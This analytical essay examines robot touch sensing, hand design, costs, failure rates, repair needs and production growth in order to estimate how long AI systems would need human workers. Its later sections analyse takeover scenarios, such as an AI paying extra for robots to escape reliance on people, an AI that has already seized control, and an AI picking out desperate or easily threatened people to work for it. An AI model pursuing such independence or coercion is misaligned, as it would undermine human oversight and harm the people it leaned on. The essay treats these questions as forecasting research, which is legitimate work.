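Teleoperation can show that a robot's body is good enough for a job, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the body is inadequate. The operator may have failed because the picture was poor, the controls were awkward, or they had no signal that a plate was slipping. The tasks people manage by teleoperation are therefore the minimum the body could do under better control.

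The controls can greatly affect how often operators succeed. In one user study described by Pei, operators using a camera-based interface never wiped a whiteboard or typed successfully. Another interface produced 17 times as many successful demonstrations as one of the alternatives.

Binder relies on this reasoning when he points to the wide range of household and tabletop tasks that people have done by operating robots with simple grippers. He also notices that the recordings include no forceful work and little use of tools. He can't tell whether the robots were incapable of such work or the researchers weren't interested in it. For those tasks, the lower bound is close to zero, so it is little help in estimating the real limit.

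*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares people and robots more directly. People did six tasks with a handheld two-fingered gripper, seeing only the picture from a camera on its wrist. They could plug in a charger in about seven seconds. The best robot policy, using the same kind of gripper and camera, succeeded in 6 of 30 attempts. So a two-fingered gripper is good enough to plug in a charger. The robot lacked either the software or the person's sense of touch, since people could feel contact anywhere on the gripper through its handle.

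### What happens when robots get touch

The Toyota Research Institute tested how much touch helps by training robots on the same demonstrations with different sensors. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) put a cheap pad with 512 sensing points on each finger of a gripper. All the robots had cameras facing the workspace, and some also had a wrist camera. Each figure below comes from 60 attempts.

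| Task | Neither touch nor wrist camera | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

About a thousand crude sensing points were enough to more than triple the success rate on all three tasks. Touch made no difference when the robot had to place a rigid block, which it could see well. Yang and colleagues used one robot, one type of sensor and one training run for each condition, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, one would expect this pattern if touch supplies information that cameras miss.

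Xiang and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They added detailed touch sensors to two camera-only policies, and neither did better overall. On the charger, the stronger policy fell from six successes to four. With an Allen key, it fell from 17 successes out of 30 to 3, because when the key slipped in its grip, it often responded as if the screw were tight. The sensors covered only the inner fingertips, so they missed collisions elsewhere on the fingers. Even when the sensors registered the relevant contact, the robots never learned to feel around for the socket as the human demonstrators had.

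Touch helped one of the four policies adapt when conditions changed. All four had learned to open a door whose knob turned 60 degrees. When the researchers switched to an identical-looking door that needed 80 degrees, three policies, including one that used touch, failed almost every time because they turned the knob only as far as before. The fourth, which also used touch, kept turning and opened the door in 53% of attempts. The benefit of touch therefore depends heavily on how a model uses the sensor.

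Robots may also need touch more while they are learning than while they are working. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained a camera-only robot to imitate the decisions of one with touch sensors. On four real tasks, the camera-only robot came within 3.75 percentage points of the one with touch sensors and did 22.5 points better than a robot trained on vision alone. In *PredTac* (2026), a model used camera images and the robot's own state to predict what its fingers would feel. Robots succeeded in 70% of attempts with predicted touch, 72% with real touch, and 21% with neither.

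These results partly support Brooks, because the robots did need touch data that ordinary video would not have supplied. But they suggest that a few robots with touch sensors could collect that data for a larger number of cheap robots, much as the volunteers with numb fingers relied on skills they had learned with normal ones. This would help least when the camera can't see the work, because the robot would have nothing to predict contact from.

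### One model with many tools

A robot might not need a humanlike hand even if it needs a sense of touch. In July 2026, Generalist AI's *towards machines with a thousand hands* described how the GEN-1 model controls five-fingered hands, power screwdrivers, tongs, whisks and about 9,000 variations of a simple gripper. When researchers changed the tool in the middle of a task, the same model continued the task with a different movement.

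The company also measured how much training on a new tool changed the model's parameters, dividing the size of the change by the size of the original parameters. The result ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and was higher for a power screwdriver than for tongs. This suggests that much of what the model had learned carries over to new tools. However, Generalist AI gives no success rates for the tools, and a model that changes very little can still perform badly.

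Other evidence on the shape of hands conflicts. Pei cites a review of 125 papers that concluded that humanlike design doesn't help a robot turn objects within its grasp. But Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 controllable joints held objects more reliably than simpler ones. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so it has an interest in that result.

Humanlike hands are becoming more capable. According to Gasgoo's *Google Releases Next-Generation Robotics Foundation Model* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics 2 used a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa to tie rubbish bags, unscrew light bulbs and seal resealable bags. The hand has 22 controllable joints and over 1,000 touch sensors in its fingertips. Sealing a bag is close to the kind of task Jang once used to show how far robots had to go. Gasgoo gives no success rates, so its report doesn't show how reliably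 the hand and model can do these tasks.

### Three kinds of work that may resist

Binder thinks robots don't need hands like ours for most production. He is least sure about work that people do by feel, work with flexible materials, and work that requires a lot of force in an awkward place. These are difficult for different physical reasons.

**Connectors and fasteners out of sight.** A plug has to line up with its socket in position and angle. If a hole is d deep and c wider than the peg, the peg can tilt by at most roughly c/d radians. The volunteers' pegs had a gap of 0.5 mm in holes 10 mm deep, which allowed about three degrees. A connector of the same depth with a gap of 0.05 mm allows only 0.3 degrees. If it is tilted further, it can wedge, and pushing harder may jam it more tightly.

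Without a view of the socket, the robot has to use the forces on the plug to work out how it is misaligned. If the robot pushes with 20 N and the plug catches 3 mm to the left of its centre, the plug twists with a torque of 0.06 newton-metres, and the robot can use the direction of the twist to work out which way to move. But friction and the pull of the cable also twist the plug, so the robot may have to try several small movements and compare the results.

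Toyota's robot inserted a plug in about half of its attempts. Its success with the opaque bag shows that touch can guide a gripper to something hidden. In ContactBench, the best policies threaded a nut onto a screw in 14 of 30 attempts. None of these tests involved a connector behind a panel, where the arm would have little room to move.

**Routing flexible cable.** Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid part, but a cable can bend differently at every point along its length. Pushing it is unreliable because it buckles, and doubling the unsupported length cuts the force it can withstand to a quarter. Pulling works better, but friction at the bends multiplies the force needed by e^(μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With μ at 0.3, two right-angle bends multiply the force by about 2.6 and four multiply it by about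 6.6. A snag is hard to tell from another bend by feel until the cable tears.

Machines already cut, strip, crimp and splice wire, but Binder knows of none that can route a whole wiring harness. Laboratory robots are only beginning to route single wires into clamps. He expects progress as video models get better at predicting how soft things move. That would help with cable the robot can see, but touch would still matter inside a wall.

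Forceful work in cramped places can tip a robot over, because a robot that pulls on a wrench also pulls itself towards the wrench. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot stands upright and pulls at a height of 1.2 metres, with its centre of mass 15 cm behind the front edge of its feet. It starts to tip at about 74 N (60 × 9.8 × 0.15 / 1.2). Loosening a seized bolt might take 100 newton-metres, which is 400 N at the end of a 25 cm wrench, or 800 N if there is room only for a wrench half as long.

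People solve this by bracing themselves, which Binder says lets them push about three times as hard. A robot could do better by clamping itself to the machine. It would still need a strong arm small enough to fit, and Inference Magazine says electric motors become much less useful when shrunk, because more of their power turns into heat. The British research agency ARIA is funding several kinds of artificial muscle to solve this problem. Industrial arms can lift more than two tonnes, but they are far too big for a crawl space. The general-purpose robots in recent demonstrations have mostly done light work.

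### Whether touch is a second common factor

Only the first kind of work depends mainly on touch. Handling cable also requires predicting accurately how a soft object will move, and loosening seized bolts requires strength and something to brace against. A breakthrough in robot skin would therefore not automate all three together. Durability is a separate problem, since a very sensitive hand can still wear out in a month.

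Touch could still be a common factor among the jobs done by feel. Toyota's pads helped with searching a bag, inserting a plug and wiping a board, although nobody designed them for any one of these. If touch sensors became cheap and tough, many trades could benefit at once. But ContactBench suggests that contact involves several skills. One policy retrieved a single utensil from a bin in 16 of 30 attempts and picked up a thin card in only 2, while another managed 14 with the card and none with the utensil. If both tasks depended on the same skill, the better policy at one should have been better at the other. (Neither policy used touch here, so better sensing might narrow the difference.)

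Broad training with touch also shows little sign yet of giving robots the head start that broad training with cameras does. Touch sensors work in many different ways, and Pei finds limited evidence that skills learned with one type carry over to another. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), a model that was already able to interpret touch readings, but had to learn how to act on them for each task, succeeded in 71% of attempts on four real tasks. FTP-1, a model with broad training in acting on touch, succeeded in 63%. Four tasks are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with robots sharing a general ability to feel contact while still having to learn how to respond to it in each trade.

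Redesigned equipment would remove some of these tasks, mostly in new plants. For example, a robot could swap out a whole failed module and repair it on a bench, where it can see and reach the parts.

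## From a capable robot to the end of reliance on people

The fourth premise of the argument for a sharp threshold is that companies will quickly build and deploy capable robots once they exist. A robot that can swap out a failed module is useful to a company only if it costs less than a mechanic. So far, companies have had little reason to deploy robots, because robots usually cost more than the people they would replace.

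### What robots cost compared with people

Anthropic's study of what work robots can do also estimated what that work would cost. As 中村 explains, the company added up the costs of buying, installing, maintaining, powering and supervising the robots to find the yearly cost of getting as much done as one person. Weighted by working time, robots can do 34% of job tasks in some setting, but they were cheaper than people for only 0.3%.

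According to 최, packing is one of the jobs where robots can compete, because they can do 97% of the work. Welding is more typical. Automating the whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking joints, would cost about five times as much as employing a welder.

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If the whole cost of automating the welder's job fell at that rate, it would take about 53 years to match the welder's pay (0.97⁵³ ≈ 0.2). Anthropic estimates that on past price trends, it will take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks. Prices would have fallen by 70% by then, and robots would still be too expensive for most of the work they can do. An immediate 20% price cut would raise the share of job tasks for which robots are cheaper only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

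Claude assumed in its cost estimates that wages and the content of jobs would stay the same. Both are likely to change over 40 years. Wages might fall in jobs where robots compete with people, which would keep people employed for longer. Companies might also reorganise welding so that nobody has to climb a ladder, which would make the work easier to automate.

### Two slow trends

What robots are able to do has also changed slowly. Over the past 50 years, Anthropic found, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. If R₀ is the share of physical work that robots cannot do today, the share left after t years at this pace is

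R(t) = R₀ × 0.98ᵗ

If the share of physical work that no robot can yet do shrinks by 2% a year, it halves in about 34 years (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). That share is now 26%, so it would fall to 13% in 2060 and 6.5% in the mid-2090s. A share that shrinks by a fixed proportion never reaches zero, so on this trend people would always have some physical work left.

Both trends come from a period when engineers had to program most robots for one job at a time. A general model could change that, and the largest savings might come from setup rather than the robot itself. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* explains that installation and setup make up most of the cost of deploying an industrial robot, because every part has to arrive in the same position for the programmed motion to work. Suppose an arm costs $50,000 and its setup $150,000. Ten years of 3% price cuts on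 the arm would reduce the total by about 7%. A model that could adapt to parts in any position and cut the setup cost by 80% would reduce the total by 60% at once.

Robot prices may also be falling faster than they used to. Forethought's *the industrial explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs have recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with the 15% to 20% the bank had earlier forecast. At 40% a year, the 70% cut would take less than two and a half years. It would be rash to assume that this rate will last long, since motors and metal cost something however many robots a factory makes. Cheaper robots also don't make installation cheaper.

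Mass production is a more dependable reason to expect lower prices. According to figures collected in *the industrial explosion*, costs in hardware industries halve with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. Removing the welding machines' fivefold disadvantage would take about 2.3 halvings, so production would have to grow by a factor of 5 to 56.

Industrial robots have not had that kind of growth. There are now 5 million of them in factories, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). Companies installed 542,000 in 2024, and installations have been flat since a surge during the pandemic, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*. At that rate, making another 5 million would take about nine years, and the learning curve predicts that prices would fall by roughly 3% to 7% a year over that period. Prices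 may have fallen slowly in the past mainly because production grew slowly. If general models made robots useful in many more jobs, production could grow faster and prices could fall faster.

These are good reasons to distrust the 40-year projection, but they are not yet evidence that the trends no longer hold. Anthropic published its figures on 30 September, before the autumn's strongest general models came out. Those models' gains have so far been mostly in simulation.

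### Independence at a higher price

A company deciding whether to buy a robot compares its cost with a worker's wage, but an AI that wanted to be independent of people might be willing to pay more. Governments sometimes pay extra to make weapons or grow food at home because they don't want to rely on a possible enemy. Similarly, an AI with enough money might pay five times a welder's wage for a machine, because people could persuade the welder to stop working.

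Such an AI would still face a physical limit. Suppose that building a robot takes B hours of labour, counting its parts, its materials and its share of the power supply, and that maintaining it takes another M hours over its life. If the robot does L hours of useful work before it wears out, a population of robots can grow without people only if

L > B + M

Market prices are a poor guide to whether robots meet this condition. If most of the price of the welding machines covers labour needed for each machine, the machines could use up more work than they deliver. If most of it covers one-time engineering or the manufacturers' profits, they could easily meet the condition.

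Before any takeover, though, the AI would mostly have to rely on robots that companies had bought for their own reasons. By Cotra's definition, AI systems would still depend on people wherever companies found human workers cheaper than robots. An AI that had already taken control could automate those jobs regardless of wages, though it might be in no hurry to do so.

### What 99% success means over a shift

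A robot that does a one-minute task makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about five times per shift, and its chance of finishing the shift without a failure is under 1% (0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008). To have a 99% chance of a shift without failures, it would need to succeed on about 99.998% of attempts.

Even where such failures do no lasting harm, they determine how many people have to stay nearby. If a robot fails in a fraction f of its attempts, makes k attempts an hour, and each failure takes a person h hours to sort out, the number of people needed per working robot is

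f × k × h

With a 1% failure rate, 60 attempts an hour and three minutes of human help per failure, each robot needs 0.03 of a person's time, or one person for about 33 robots. That is a large saving for a factory owner, but ten million working robots would still need 300,000 people on duty. Reducing that to 1,000 people would require a failure rate of about one in 30,000 attempts.

Robots might instead fix one another's failures. Binder argues that a process that goes right 99.9% of the time is good enough if the AI can recognise unusual events and direct the machines to deal with them. This would work well for a dropped part, but less well if the second robot failed for the same reason as the first, for example because neither could feel whether a hidden connector was straight.

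### Robots that break every week

Robots also have to last. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days. He says a robot would not be worth buying if, for example, it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had ground down.

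A robot that works slowly and breaks down could easily take much longer to pay for itself than the six weeks Binder estimates. That estimate assumes that a $30,000 robot works as fast as a person and saves about $5,000 a week. At a third of a person's speed, it would save $1,680 a week and take 18 weeks to pay for itself, even if the computing needed to control it were free. If it also broke down every week and each repair cost $1,680, it would never pay for itself.

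Repairing a large fleet would also require many workers. If 100 million robots each broke down once a week and a person took four hours to repair one, repairs would take ten million people working 40 hours a week. If each robot broke down once every two years instead, fewer than 100,000 people could do the repairs.

Weekly breakdowns would be less of a problem for AI systems whose robots could repair each other. If a robot worked 140 hours between breakdowns and another robot needed ten hours to fix it, repairs would take only about 7% of the fleet's working time, not counting the work of making spare parts. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could manage by constantly repairing or replacing them. But general repair is among the tasks existing robots do worst. Until they improve at it, every additional robot means more repairs for people to do.

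More capable AI would help engineers design tougher robots, but they would still have to test them. An article in Inference Magazine points out that computer simulation is an imperfect substitute for putting a material through a month of intense use. If a new robot hand needed ten successive designs, each tested for a month, the tests alone would take ten months. Engineers could save time by testing several designs at once or using heavier loads to wear them out sooner, and a very capable AI would probably need fewer attempts. According to the article, AI would reduce these cycles of design and testing but not eliminate them.

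### How long it would take to build enough robots

Factories make few humanoid robots today, around 10,000 a year by Cotra's estimate. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, and that Figure and 1X have opened factories that can make about 10,000 robots a year, with plans to reach 100,000 within a few years. Tesla has talked about converting a car production line to make a million a year. Binder is sceptical of these plans, and notes that the 10,000 robots Tesla had promised for 2025 had still not appeared.

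Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all of a person's abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. In an earlier part of his series on the AI industrial explosion, Binder found that making robots at scale would take only a few years once people knew what to build. He notes that making millions a year would need only a fraction of the industrial capacity now used for cars.

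Lee and Binder disagree partly because they start counting at different points. Lee includes the years spent making an expensive prototype durable and cheap, while Binder starts when the design is ready. They also assume different growth rates. The table shows how long it would take to build various numbers of robots, starting from 10,000 in the first year.

| Total robots built | If output doubles every year | If output triples every year |
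|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 years | 5 years |
| 100 million | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years | 11 years |

With yearly doubling, Cotra's example in the debate, it would take 13 to 17 years to build 100 million to a billion robots, which is within Lee's range. To build that many in Binder's few years, production would have to start much higher or grow much faster. Both are possible if car factories switch to making robots, or if robots help build more robot factories.

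*The industrial explosion* predicts that growth would speed up for the second reason. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the number of robots doubled every year at first, and the growth rate then doubled after every five doublings, reaching 100 million robots would take about eight years instead of 13. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, it would take less than two years, though by then new robots would have to appear faster than anyone could build the factories to make them.

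Even this would be slow compared with software. Forethought points out that developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system immediately, whereas making millions of perfect humanoid robots would take years. During those years, robots would gradually take over more jobs from people, mostly where robots were most valuable. A commenter on Inference Magazine's article describes a similar process, in which people build the factories and do the research that leads to better robots, each round goes faster than the last, and eventually the work can continue without people.

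How long this period lasts also depends on how many robots the AI systems need. Much human work serves only human needs, so they wouldn't have to replace every worker. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies. With yearly doubling, reaching the first million would take half as long as reaching 100 million.

### How many people the AI systems would still need

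Nobody has counted the people who sustain today's AI systems, so Cotra's figure of tens of millions is only a guess. To count them, someone would have to map the whole production chain and work out how many people could die without affecting the systems.

The share of work automated can rise while the number of people needed stays the same. Suppose 20 million people do all the physical work for the AI systems. If machines take over 99% of the work and production then grows a hundredfold, the remaining 1% still occupies 20 million people. A chart of the automated share would make the transition look nearly finished, although the AI systems would need as many people as before.

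The number of workers an AI needed would also affect how easily people could refuse to help. An AI that needed 20 million workers would need about one in every 400 people alive. It would have to keep them fed, housed and willing to work, and it could hardly do so in secret. An AI that needed a thousand would need about one person in eight million, and could look for them among people who were desperate, loyal to it or easy to threaten. At 99.9% automation, it could be in either position, depending on the size of its economy.

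In the debate, Cotra suggested that there might be millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do odd jobs, as in today's most automated factories. Lee didn't find this plausible. He expected that far more people would be needed because so many products and materials each need somebody on site, but he didn't know whether the number would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

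The disagreement depends on how many sites would still need people. Keeping one person on duty at a site around the clock takes a little over four people, each working 40 of the week's 168 hours. A thousand people could therefore cover about 240 sites. If the AI systems depended on 10,000 mines, power plants, factories and depots, they would need about 42,000 people, even with only one on duty at each.

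The number would be much lower if problems could wait. If each site needed an hour of human help a day, and a travelling worker could provide 20 hours a week after allowing for travel, 3,500 people could look after all 10,000 sites. Thousands of people could therefore be enough if the work is rare and not urgent, and if the AI systems can manage with a limited number of sites. Lee's higher figure is more likely if the systems need anything like the variety of products the present economy makes, or if a stopped machine does serious damage before help arrives.

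AI systems could also depend on fewer places. They could keep larger stocks of spare parts, close small mines, or stop making products that only people want. They could also keep the AI population smaller, but that would help less than it might seem, because making half as many chips still requires every step of chip-making. These changes don't require new robots, so the number of people needed could fall even in years when robots did not improve.

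### People as the hands of an AI

The last people needed could be non-experts, such as the workers with cameras and earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discuss, though Lee hopes people wouldn't accept this arrangement. Lee and Forethought both expect AI-directed human labour to become useful before robots can replace it.

When a pump fails behind a bank of pipes, an AI might read the manual, compare the pump's readings with thousands of earlier faults, and conclude that a connector has come loose. If its robot can't find the connector by touch, a person with no training could reach in, describe what they feel, and push the plug until it clicks. Binder thinks jobs like this, done by feel and out of sight, may be among the last in which people have an advantage over machines.

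Workers directed by AI would be less useful when the hard part of a task is the physical skill. An AI can tell someone through an earpiece where to weld, but the person still needs practice to make a sound joint. The AI also can't feel a faint vibration through a camera, and a beginner may not know to mention it. AI direction can replace written or recorded knowledge much more easily than it can replace physical skill.

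This arrangement could prolong AI's reliance on people. A company that can hire a directed worker for $30 an hour has little reason to spend millions on a robot for a rare repair. But the worker's camera would record each repair from the worker's point of view, and developers already train robots on such video. Each job done under direction would give robots another example to learn from, although the video would not show how hard the worker pushed.

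The threshold would then be less sharp than the original argument suggests, because AI systems would stop needing different kinds of people at different times. They might first be able to do without most engineers, then without most skilled tradespeople, and only later without people for tasks that mainly require dexterity, such as reaching behind a pump. AI systems could still need millions of people throughout the first stage, even as each person became easier to replace.
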